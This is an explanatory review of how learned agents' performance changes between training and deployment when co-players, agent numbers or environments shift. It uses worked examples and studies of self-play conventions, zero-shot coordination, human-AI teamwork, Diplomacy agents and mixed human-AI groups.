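# Distribution shift in multi-agent systems: how learned behavior changes with the number of agents, the population and the environment

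## What changes between training and deployment when other agents are present

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system encounters in training and those it encounters in use. In the simplest setting, the system predicts a label $y$ from an input $x$, and the training examples follow some joint distribution $p(x,y)$. If the cases in use follow a different distribution, a good score on examples held out from training is weak evidence of how well the system will perform.

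Statisticians sort these shifts by which part of the joint distribution moves:

- Covariate shift: the inputs $p(x)$ change while the relation $p(y|x)$ stays. A pedestrian detector that learned from daytime photographs goes to work at night.
- Label shift: the labels $p(y)$ change while $p(x|y)$ stays. A diagnostic model that learned from winter patients meets far fewer flu cases in July, though flu looks the same.
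- Concept shift: the relation $p(y|x)$ itself changes. After a market crash, the same house sells for a third less.

In these examples the system's output has little or no effect on its next input, but an agent's actions partly determine what it observes next. So do the actions of any other agents in the same environment, which are called its co-players. An agent's policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that maps its observations to its actions.

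### Markov games

The standard model of this situation is the Markov game. Shapley proposed the underlying idea in 1953, and Littman brought it to reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards, in 1994. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, define it by a set of $n$ agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition rule $P$, a reward function $R_i$ for each agent, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At each step every agent $i$ draws an action $a_i$ from its policy $\pi_i(\cdot|s)$. The environment draws the next state $s'$ from $P(s'|s,a_1,\dots,a_n)$, and each agent collects its reward. Agent $i$'s expected return is

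$$J_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_{i,t}\big],$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the reward that agent $i$ collects at step $t$. All $n$ policies appear on the left-hand side. With a single agent and fixed dynamics, there is a best policy that training can search for. In a Markov game, an agent generally has no single best policy, because its best response depends on what the others do.

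*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same model and writes out the probability of a whole history of play $\tau$. With $\rho$ for the distribution of starting states, it is

$$\Pr(\tau)=\rho(s_0)\prod_{t\ge 1}\Big[P(s_t|s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\prod_{j=1}^{n}\pi_j(a^j_{t-1}|s_{t-1})\Big].$$

A developer who freezes one policy after training fixes only one factor of the inner product over agents. The other $n-1$ factors are the co-players' policies, which can still change in deployment, as can $n$ itself and the environment's $\rho$ and $P$.

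### Co-players as part of the dynamics

Now take the side of one agent. It picks $a_i$, the others pick their actions $a_{-i}$, and a new state follows. Averaged over what the others might do, the transition rule that this agent faces is

$$P_i(s'|s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}|s)\,P(s'|s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this equation and concludes from it that $P_i$ can change even when the environment $P$ does not. Many training methods treat the co-players as part of the environment, so an agent trained this way cannot distinguish a change of partners from a change in the environment's own dynamics.

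Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. Each steers to its own right or its own left. If both make the same choice they pass, and if the choices differ they end up nose to nose. One car is the learned agent, and in training the oncoming car keeps right 95% of the time. Summing over the partner's two actions gives

$$P_i(\text{pass}\,|\,\text{right})=0.95\times 1+0.05\times 0=0.95$$

and 0.05 for steering left, so the agent learns to keep right. In deployment the oncoming cars keep right only 30% of the time. The same sum now gives 0.30 for right and 0.70 for left. The agent goes on keeping right and fails in seven encounters out of ten. The road has not changed at all.

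With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for a block, the agent's average reward has fallen by 0.65 per encounter. A driver who knew the new odds and switched to the left would still pass only 70% of the time, so 0.25 of the loss comes from less predictable traffic and 0.40 from the agent's habit of keeping right. If the partners' rate of keeping right had fallen to 60% instead, keeping right would still have been the best choice, and retraining could not have recovered the lost 0.35 unless the agent had some way to tell the oncoming cars apart.

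Statisticians call this concept shift, since the same state and action now lead to a different outcome. It is also covariate shift, because the agent spends much of its time in a situation it hardly practiced. Head-on standoffs, in which one agent has to reverse, followed 5% of encounters in training and follow 70% in deployment. A change of partners will usually cause both kinds of shift at once, which limits how much the standard distinction between them helps here.

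In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on the US rule of moving right for emergency vehicles and another on the Indian rule of moving left. Each rule is a convention, an arbitrary way of coordinating that works only if others share it. A vision model then described the same road scenes to both copies. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this fine-tuning. Because the models are old and the experimenters chose rules that conflict, the 77.5% figure does not estimate the failure rate on real roads. The experiment does illustrate that a pair can fail even when each model drives correctly by the rules it learned.

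### Performance as a function of three things

Write the performance of a fixed policy $\pi$ as $J(\pi;N,\mu,m)$. Here $N$ is the number of agents, $\mu$ is the distribution that the co-players come from, and $m$ is the environment, meaning its transition rule, rewards and starting states. To compute it, draw $N-1$ co-players from $\mu$, let everyone play in $m$, and average the agent's return over many such draws. The deployment gap is the difference between two of these values,

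$$\text{Gap}=J(\pi;N,\mu,m)-J(\pi;N',\mu',m'),$$

with the plain letters for training and the primed ones for use. On the narrow road $N=2$ and $m$ is constant, so the whole gap of 0.65 comes from $\mu$. Trivedi and colleagues define their gap the same way, as training performance minus deployment performance, but do not split the conditions into parts.

The shares of a performance drop attributed to the number of agents and to the change of partners can depend on which is changed first, even though the total drop is the same. Suppose a trip succeeds only if the agent gets past every oncoming car without a block. The number of oncoming cars rises from one to five, and the partners change as before, lowering the chance of getting past each car from 0.95 to 0.30. Success on the whole trip falls from 0.95 to $0.30^5$, or about 0.002. If the number of cars changes first, it accounts for 0.18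 of the drop (that is, $0.95-0.95^5$). If it changes after the partners, it accounts for 0.30. The shares differ because each extra encounter multiplies the effect of the partners' habits. An analysis that attributes a failure to scale or to unfamiliar partners therefore needs to state what it held fixed.

In *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues describe each agent by a vector of capabilities, such as speed or accuracy, and look for policies that do well on average over a distribution of teams. Assuming that rewards and transitions depend linearly on capabilities, they prove bounds on how much the best achievable return can change when the team changes. When one agent replaces another, the bound is proportional to that agent's influence on events times the largest difference between the old and new capabilities. When an agent leaves,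 the bound depends on how far its capabilities are from a weighted average of the remaining agents' capabilities, so the team loses nothing if the two match. If a team keeps a policy made for a different lineup, its return falls short of the new best by at most twice the corresponding bound.

These limits cover agents' capabilities but not their habits. Two oncoming cars with the same engine and brakes have the same capability vector even if one keeps right and the other keeps left. Mahajan and colleagues choose the whole team's policies together, so this mismatch does not arise in their setting.

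*Partial Action Replacement* (2025), a work on learning from fixed records of team play, has a result that does apply to habits. It measures how much an agent's policy has changed by the total variation distance (TV): half the sum of the absolute differences between old and new action probabilities, in the state where that is largest. If the agents in a set $S$ change from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_i'$, the distribution of visited states moves by at most

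$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_{i\in S}\text{TV}(\pi_i,\pi_i').$$

Because the limit sums the agents' changes, it grows only in proportion to how many of them change, even though the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. However, it is a weak guide to the size of a real shift. The oncoming driver changed by 0.65, which with a discount factor of 0.9 gives a limit of 5.85, but two distributions can never be more than 1 apart. The limit also covers only which states the agents visit, and even a small shift in those can do serious harm if the new states are collisions.

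### Learning instability, sampling error and feedback

A deployment gap is easily confused with non-stationarity, which occurs when several agents learn together and each update to one agent's policy changes $P_i$ for all the others. Non-stationarity can make training fail, but it ends when the developers freeze the policies. A deployment gap is the difference between the conditions at that point and the conditions of use, and it can be large even if training went smoothly. For example, an agent whose only training partner never changed would have faced no non-stationarity, but it might well do worst with unfamiliar partners.

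Sampling error comes from counting too few encounters. If an agent's true passing rate is 95%, a test of 40 encounters has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, so sampling error could easily explain a score of 90% but not a score of 30%. More encounters with the training partners make the estimate of that 95% more precise, but they don't reduce shift. The number of partners also matters, because ten thousand encounters with three partners still provide a sample of only three from $\mu$. An agent that practiced only in self-play, with copies of itself, has sampled roughly one partner.

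Conditions can also change during deployment. Trivedi and colleagues distinguish exogenous change, such as the seasons, from endogenous change, which the deployed policy causes when people, institutions or other algorithms adjust to it. In the endogenous case, $\mu'$ and $m'$ depend on $\pi$.

### Language-model agents

Much of this theory was developed for reinforcement-learning agents that practice one game many times. Developers of LLM agents, which make decisions using a large language model with tools, memory and written instructions, have mostly not had to think about $\mu$. In the usual pipeline, as Trivedi and colleagues describe it, developers pretrain the model on a fixed body of text, train it further against a frozen reward model (a network that scores its outputs), and then work to raise its scores on fixed test suites. Nothing in that sequence reacts to the model. A benchmark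 keeps the same questions as the model improves, whereas a rival bidder would change its bids.

Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI systems were "developed and tested in isolation" because deployments with many interacting agents were still rare or tightly controlled, and because single agents already posed enough unsolved problems. The first reason is weaker now. Testing in isolation is also more practical, because a fixed test is easy to repeat and gives comparable scores, while a test with co-players requires someone to choose them. In a position paper, Trivedi and colleagues call for tests with co-players that adapt and scores that are comparable across runs and populations. They find no existing approach that meets all their requirements, though they expect single-agent methods to keep working in narrow domains. Some developers also train models alongside other agents, as *Learning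 Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* shows.

Hammond and colleagues describe the general problem in much the same terms as the formula for $P_i$. Learned systems can perform badly in contexts unlike their training, and other agents' actions and adaptations are a key source of new contexts. Single-agent methods ignore these or at best treat them as external. Hammond and colleagues worry more about agents with mixed motives than about agents that want the same outcome, which might use a common language to settle questions such as which side of the road to drive on. A negotiating agent, for example, has to guess which deals its counterparts will accept. If its counterparts in training all bargained in similar ways, it can be catastrophically overconfident when the stakes are high.

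### A classification of shifts

Researchers have used terms such as scalability, robustness and generalization for all of these changes, often without specifying which condition changed. A "scalable" method may handle more agents but still require them all to have the same role. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025) sorts the literature by what researchers are evaluating. Learning adaptability is whether a training method still works if the population grows or central information is no longer available. Policy adaptability is whether a trained policy can handle the conditions of use, and with what trade-offs. Scenario-driven adaptability is whether a benchmark varies conditions in a controlled enough way to show where a method fails.

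The deployment gap falls under policy adaptability. The shifts that the review lists there line up fairly well with $N$, $\mu$ and $m$.

| Shift in the review | Part of $J(\pi;N,\mu,m)$ | On the narrow road |
|---|---|---|
| Task and dynamics: new goals, layouts or transition rules | $m$ | Ice, or a road with passing bays |
| Population and role: other numbers of agents, other roles or interfaces | $N$, partly $\mu$ | Five oncoming cars, or a truck that cannot leave the middle |
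| Partner and convention: co-players from other training runs | $\mu$ | Oncoming cars that keep left |

Roles are harder to classify. Hu and colleagues group them with the number of agents, but a truck among the oncoming cars changes the kinds of agents on the road even if their number stays the same. Their evaluation protocol helps with this because it specifies a source condition, a target condition and one controlled change between them, such as going from five agents to ten while keeping the rewards the same.

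The review also recommends that evaluators state how much adaptation they allow, and it lists four levels: the unchanged policy, extra context with no change to the network's weights, fine-tuning or online updates, and full retraining. On the narrow road, the frozen agent scores 0.30. An agent that could watch a few cars go by and switch sides, without any change to its weights, might get close to 0.70. A retrained agent might too, although Hu and colleagues do not accept full retraining as evidence that the original policy was adaptable. The same change in traffic therefore produces a gap of 0.65 or about 0.25, depending on how much adaptation the test permits.

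## Partners and opponents not met in training

In the narrow road example, the partners' habits were assumed. In practice, an agent often trains with copies of itself, whose habits emerge from the same updates as its own. Such an agent can fail with the first agent it meets from outside its training, even if the number of agents and the environment stay the same.

### How self-play settles on a convention

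*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a one-move game to show how this happens. Two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. They receive a reward only if they choose the same lever. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

If player 2 chooses lever $k$ with probability $q_k$, and the lever's reward is $r_k$, then choosing it is worth $r_kq_k$ to player 1. Before training, both copies choose almost at random, so every $q_k$ is close to 0.1. The first nine levers are therefore worth about 0.10 each and the tenth about 0.09. Suppose the random starting weights put lever 4 at 0.11. It is then slightly better than the others, so the next update makes player 1 choose it more often. Player 2 is a copy, so it also chooses lever 4 more often, which raises the lever's value again. Eventually both copies choose lever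 4 every time and score 1, the most the game allows. Nothing in the game favors lever 4, so a run with another random seed might end on lever 7.

Two agents from separate training runs have each settled on one of nine levers, so they match about one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. Changing only the partner's random seed therefore produces a deployment gap of 0.89.

Choosing the lever that gives 0.9 would have worked every time. It is the only one that a stranger can single out, because the other nine all give the same reward of 1. (The game assumes that the levers have no names or positions that both players know. Otherwise, both could choose the leftmost one.) But self-play that finds the best joint score never settles on the 0.9 lever, because a pair of copies can get 1 by choosing one of the others together.

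In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints from a limited supply. The maximum score is 25. Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained twelve agents with one self-play method, using four network designs and three seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 in cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs. In one cross-play pair, an agent used a particular color hint to mean that its partner should discard the first card, but the partner took it as an instruction to play the second.

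### The joint policy correlation matrix

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed a way to measure the loss. They repeat the same training several times, changing only the seed, and each run produces a policy for player 1 and a policy for player 2. In the joint policy correlation matrix, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the two players' average total reward when player 1 comes from run $i$ and player 2 from run $j$. Pairs that trained together are on the diagonal, and all other entries are pairs of strangers. If $\bar D$ is the mean of the diagonal and $\bar O$ the mean of the rest, the average proportional loss is

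$$R_-=\frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D}.$$

Average proportional loss is the share of reward that agents lose when they play with agents from other training runs instead of those they trained with. For self-play in the lever game, it would be 89%. Lanctot and colleagues measured this loss in small grid worlds where each agent sees only part of the map. Agents earn points in laser tag by hitting each other with a beam, in gathering by collecting apples, and in pathfind when both reach their destinations.

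| Game and map | Trained together | Strangers | Loss | Loss after training on policy mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | none |

(The published figures for small3 do not quite fit together: the averages imply losses of 60.7% and 13.1%.)

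Gathering and pathfind need hardly any coordination, and agents perform almost as well there with partners they didn't train with. In laser tag, performance with unfamiliar opponents drops more on larger maps, where each agent sees a smaller part of the map. This is plausibly because an agent that can't see its opponent has to guess the opponent's position from the habits of the partner it trained with.

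The last column shows scores for agents that trained against mixtures of policies from several levels of training. With familiar partners on the largest map, they scored slightly less than ordinary agents (18.72 against 20.15), but with unfamiliar partners they scored far more (15.90 against 5.71). The unfamiliar partners, however, came from the same algorithm and network design, so the test provides little evidence about partners from another developer.

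Unfamiliar partners can improve a team's performance if their behavior fits a trained agent's preferences. In Matiisen, Labash and colleagues' *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), three agents had to cover three landmarks, and the trained team succeeded in 48% of episodes. One agent had formed a strong preference for landmark 3. When two agents that always went to the other two landmarks replaced its partners, the team succeeded in 78% of episodes. When the replacements left one of those landmarks free instead, the success rate was 5% or 2%, depending on the landmark.

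### Human partners in Overcooked

By 2019, agents trained mostly against other agents, and never against humans, were beating human experts at Go and Dota. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to the games being competitive. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent can only benefit from the opponent's mistakes. In the paper's small example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human errs. If the two instead share a reward, the agent follows a joint plan worth 8 points but gets 1 when the human does not play the expected part.

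Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in one of five kitchen layouts put three onions in a pot, wait, and deliver the soup for 20 points. The researchers had about 16 recorded games between people on each layout, and trained two models on separate halves of this data to predict what a person would do next. One model served as a training partner, and the other stood in for a human during tests.

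Agents from self-play did much worse with the stand-in than with themselves. So did agents from population-based training, where a group of agents practice together and copies of the best replace the worst. Both kinds of agent often struggled to match one that simply imitated human play. An agent that had trained directly with the stand-in scored far higher, so much of the drop came from the other agents' own habits, not just the stand-in's clumsiness.

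Sixty people then played, each with one type of agent on all five layouts. Overall, the agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher than the self-play and population-based agents. It was ahead on three layouts and roughly level with the better of the other two agents on the rest. The difference was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt and the simulated partner did not.

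In a kitchen with two pots, self-play agents used only the top one and waited there while their partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they expected traffic to move in one direction for each part of the task, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. Each agent had trained in only one kitchen. Carroll and colleagues thought that training across many layouts might produce more general habits, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines this idea with training with varied partners.

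### Strong agents and incompatible equilibria in Diplomacy

These are fairly small agents in simple games, and Diplomacy is a good test of whether more training would solve the problem. Seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe and give their orders at once. An attack usually needs support from another unit, and a support order works only if it matches the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version the players cannot talk, so two temporary allies face something like the lever game on most turns. Seven equally good players would average a score of 14.3% each.

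In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play with no human data. In a two-player version of the game, it beat top human players, with an average score of 87% over 26 games. In the seven-player game, where equal players would average about 14.3%, one DORA scored 11.0% among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built from human games. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%, so DORA was not weak, at least when most of the other players were copies of it. DORAs from separate training runs also did badly against each other. One scored 7.5% among six copies of the other, and the other scored 3.2% among six copies of the first.

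The difference between the two versions comes from what a Nash equilibrium guarantees in each. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player gains by changing only its own policy. A two-player zero-sum game can have many, but a policy from any one of them guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent. (DORA only approximates such a policy. An opponent that Bakhtin and colleagues trained to beat it in the two-player version won 90.5% of games.) With seven players there is no such guarantee, and a policy that is optimal in one equilibrium may do very badly among players who follow another. Self-play finds one of the equilibria, and which one depends on where training started.

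In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the same group argues that in cooperative settings self-play alone can fail with humans even with infinite compute and memory, because people use only a small subset of the possible conventions. Their remedy is to keep the agent close to human play. They train an imitation policy $\tau_i$ on human games and change player $i$'s objective from its expected reward $u_i$ to

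$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda_i D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i),$$

where the last term measures how far the policy is from the imitation. A large $\lambda_i$ gives human-like play and a small one gives play that mostly pursues reward. Their agent, Diplodocus, treats the other players as a mixture of both types while using a small $\lambda$ for most of its own moves.

Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, with one agent and six humans in each game. One version of Diplodocus had an average score of 27% and ranked first of the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. Starting self-play from a human-like policy was not enough to match Diplodocus. In a separate test against a mix of other agents, an agent that started from such a policy and then trained without any constraint to stay close to it scored 15%, against 28% or 29% for Diplodocus.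 Its play drifted away from human play during training.

Human data makes an agent compatible with the people who produced it, and the tournament's players were much the same kind of online player. That compatibility doesn't extend to every player. The best human-initialized agent of 2021 scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but 3.2% against six DORAs.

### Language-model agents and a lying informant

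LLM agents share natural languages and much of their training text, so they start with many of the same conventions. They have had less practice with co-players that mislead them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tests how well the company's Claude models cope with such a co-player.

In each episode, a listener makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it cannot observe, such as which of two routes to take. Its only information comes from four scripted scouts, each of which reports on part of the world. Three are honest, and the fourth lies at a preset rate about things that affect the decision. The scouts' reports overlap, so a lie will eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody warns the listener that a source may be unreliable.

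Anthropic compares the models with two simple rules. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, even when they contradict each other. "Learn who lies" ignores the liar once its reports have contradicted those of two other scouts. Newer models came closer to the second rule, which is the better one. As the liar lied more often in the route task, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 0.85, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models, a smaller and cheaper line, fell to as low as 0.62.

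Anthropic attributes the credulity to models having had little exposure to deceptive senders, since most applications have them carry out users' requests. In terms of the deployment gap, $\mu$ has changed from co-players that are nearly always honest to a group in which one in four is not. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because the models differ in much more than the co-players they had in training. The liar was also easy to catch, because it was alone, never changed its behavior, and told lies that could be checked against honest reports. Two scouts telling the same lie would defeat even the "learn who lies" rule. Making models more suspicious in general would cause other failures, as Anthropic notes, because sometimes the one dissenting source is right.

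### Whether diverse training partners are enough

The most popular remedy is to train with many kinds of partners. If the training population already includes the partners the agent meets later, no shift in $\mu$ remains.

To benefit from a varied pool of partners, an agent also needs time to watch its partner and adjust. In one version of the lever game, an agent trains with nine frozen partners, one for each lever that pays 1. If the agent has a single move, it will match at most one partner in nine, whichever lever it chooses. If it has ten moves with the same partner, it can copy the partner's last lever from the second move on and score about 9.1 out of 10.

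#### Fictitious co-play

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 self-play partners for Overcooked with different random seeds and kept three snapshots of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. They then froze all 96 snapshots and trained a new agent to do as well as possible with the whole pool.

The new agent and a model of a human player together delivered 10.6 soups per episode. When the agent was trained without the two earlier snapshots of each partner, they delivered 4.7. That smaller training pool still held 32 separately trained partners, presumably with a range of conventions, so most of the benefit seems to have come from practice with partners who play badly. In a study with 114 people, the agent outscored the alternatives, including one trained with a model of human play, and participants preferred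 it.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person whom a pool of self-play partners does not represent. In a kitchen that has both onions and tomatoes, onion soup takes fewer moves, so all the self-play partners learn to make it. When someone who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, an agent trained with these partners spoils it. Adding partners trained from more random seeds would not help, because they would make onion soup too.

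Later methods try to widen the pool of training partners, and *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) covers two. CoMeDi trains partners to score badly with one another, so that they have to play differently, and adds a term that discourages sabotage. GAMMA fits a generative model to examples of play and draws new partners from it. Either method might produce a tomato cook, but neither is guaranteed to, because CoMeDi's partners need not differ in the ways that people do, and a generative model mostly recombines the kinds of play in its data.

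The agent also never trained with partners that adapt. The pool's partners were all frozen, so it learned to follow them. If two followers played the lever game and started on different levers, each would copy the other's last lever, so they would swap levers on every move and never match.

#### Other-play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues take another approach and remove the arbitrary choices from training. They start from the game's symmetries, a set $\Phi$ of relabelings that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, these are all the ways to reorder the nine levers that pay 1. Self-play maximizes $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$, the return of the two players' policies together. Other-play maximizes

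$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\,J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)),$$

so the partner has the same policy, but with its labels shuffled at random. An agent that always picks lever 4 now faces a partner that picks any of the nine, and scores 0.11. An agent that picks the 0.9 lever faces a partner that does the same, because no relabeling moves that lever, and scores 0.9. In Hanabi, the shuffled labels are the card colors.

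Other-play raised the cross-play average in Hanabi from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable. Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with runs that differed only in their seed, so its score with similarly trained agents was a poor predictor of its score with people.

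The proof that other-play is the best choice is informal, according to *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), and it assumes that the partner uses other-play too. A partner who always pulls lever 4 out of habit will never match an other-play agent. Some private conventions also survive the shuffling. One Hanabi agent used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", which works the same way however the colors are relabeled.

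Developers also have to supply the symmetries, which are computationally hard to find, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. Their method avoids this problem by training agents in levels, with each level learning to respond to the one below it. Hu, Lerer and colleagues had tried this without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive results by training all the levels at the same time.

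#### Minimax choice of partners

A pool leaves open how often the agent should practice with each partner. Many methods sample partners evenly, which prepares the agent for an even mix. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, let an adversary choose the mix $\beta$ instead:

$$\max_\pi\min_\beta U(\pi,\beta),$$

where $U$ is the agent's expected score. The resulting policy does at least as well against any other mix of the same pool as it does against the worst one.

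On the narrow road, suppose the pool contains two drivers the agent cannot tell apart, one who keeps right 95% of the time and one who does so 30% of the time. If training samples them equally, the agent learns to keep right and scores 0.95 with the first driver and 0.30 with the second, an average of 0.625. The minimax policy picks a side by tossing a coin and scores 0.50 with both, which is 0.20 higher in the worst case and 0.125 lower on average.

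This method would fail if the pool included a truck that cannot leave the middle of the road. Every policy scores zero with the truck, so the adversary would always choose it and the agent would learn nothing. Villin and colleagues therefore also consider regret, the difference between the agent's score and the best possible score with that partner. The truck causes no regret because the best possible score with it is zero. With only the two drivers in the pool, the policy that minimizes the worst regret keeps right 69% of the time and scores 0.67 and 0.42.

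In experiments that included a cooking task from the Melting Pot test suite and partners from outside the pool, the method produced more robust agents than self-play or sampling partners evenly. However, the inequality covers only mixtures of partners in the pool, and changing the mix cannot prepare the agent for a kind of driver that the pool lacks.

#### Inference from behavior and mixed training pools

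An agent could infer what a new partner wants instead of preparing for each kind of partner. In *MetaMind*, Wang, Shelim and colleagues (2026) train an agent to infer its own goals from its own actions and then apply the same inference to others. They report better results on multi-agent tasks with few examples than earlier methods, but the approach relies on other agents acting roughly as this one would if it had their goals. This can fail when agents share a goal but follow different conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on.

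In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google, train agents against a mixed pool of players, and the agents learn to infer what kind of player they are facing as a by-product. The agents play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Half of an agent's games are against another learning agent. The other half are against simple fixed players, each defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. An agent can tell which kind it is facing only from how the other player behaves.

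Agents from this pool learned to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting if they trained only with other learners, or if they received a label identifying the opponent. Weis and colleagues explain that without labels, an agent has to adapt to its opponent during the game. This leaves it open to extortion, in which the opponent makes cooperation the agent's best response and still takes the larger share. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other toward cooperation. In their account, labels remove the need to adapt during the game, so this process never starts.

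When Weis and colleagues froze an adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort the frozen one. A deployed agent with fixed weights is vulnerable to the same extortion if others can practice against it. The fixed players in the training pool also remembered only one round, so an opponent that cooperates for fifty rounds and then defects is unlike those the agent met in training.

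VentureBeat described the method as a way to train LLM agents, but the experiments used only small networks playing this one game. In the same article, Alexander Meulemans, one of the researchers, recommended that developers use mixed pools of co-players. The article suggests varying the co-players' system prompts, fine-tuning or underlying policies. Co-players that differ only in their prompts share the same weights and probably behave alike in many ways.

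## Mixed populations and populations of identical models

Suppose the oncoming cars on the narrow road keep right 95% of the time. Each driver may decide separately, with a 5% chance of going left. Or all the cars may run the same software, which keeps right on 95% of days and goes left on the rest, say because fog hides a road sign. In both cases, an agent that keeps right passes a single car with probability 0.95. On a trip past five cars, it avoids any block 77% of the time if the drivers decide separately ($0.95^5$) and 95% of the time if the cars share software. But with shared software, every agent that keeps right is blocked at every encounter on a foggy day.

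Both populations have the same share of each behavior and differ only in how alike the drivers are. Either property can change between training and use, and a test with the correct shares can still fail to show what happens on foggy days.

### Shares when agents act separately

The shares of different kinds of agents in a population are easiest to study when agents don't react to each other. *Ready from Day 1* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Amazon, with up to 500,000 agents that each reorder stock for one product. The agents use the same limited capacity for receiving goods. A central planner announces a charge for using that capacity, and each agent orders less in response. To set the charge, the planner needs a forecast of the total reduction in orders.

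That total depends on the mix. Suppose half the orders come from products whose agents cut back by 40% under a certain charge, and half from products whose agents cut back by 10%. The charge then cuts total orders by 25%. If the more responsive products' share of orders drops to a fifth, the same charge cuts total orders by only 16%. A planner who still expects 25% will receive 84 truckloads instead of 75, although no agent has changed its behavior.

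Wang and colleagues sorted products into ten groups by demand, then shifted the mix by giving more weight to the high-demand or the low-demand groups. Average weekly demand varied 30-fold across the resulting populations. A forecasting model given only summary features of the whole population had an error of about 13% on the original mix and above 20% on strongly shifted ones. Their population-aware model summarizes each agent's recent history, groups similar agents and weights each group by its share. Its error stayed near 10% under moderate shifts but also grew under extreme ones. A sample of about 20,000 products was enough to forecast for all 500,000.

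Wang and colleagues trained the population-aware model on mixes shifted along the same demand scale, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of shift, such as a new type of product. The task was also fairly easy because each agent responds only to the charge. The total is therefore a simple sum, which a forecaster can compute from the shares and each group's response.

### Mixes that change their members' behavior

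When agents react to each other, adding up their individual behavior no longer predicts what the group will do. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put people and LLM agents in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, participants were paired at random, and both members of a pair described the same abstract figure in one sentence. They then saw each other's sentence and a similarity score, which determined their payoff. Chen and colleagues measured consensus as the average similarity of the descriptions in the last round.

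| AI agents in the group | Share | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 8 | 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 12 | 50% | 0.59 |
| 18 | 75% | 0.73 |

A few AI agents slightly strengthened the consensus, a moderate share badly weakened it, and a large majority restored it. Linear interpolation between the 12.5% and 75% AI groups would have given about 0.74 for a group that is one-third AI.

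The agents all ran the same model, so they started with similar descriptions, and they changed them less than people did. Three agents were too few to move the group toward their descriptions. Eight or twelve were enough to compete with the human descriptions but not to replace them. With eighteen, the six people moved toward the agents' descriptions. The group with three agents settled on descriptions with words like "rabbit" and "sit", and the one with eighteen on words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical". People in the group with eighteen agents agreed less with the final description, even though they had adopted it.

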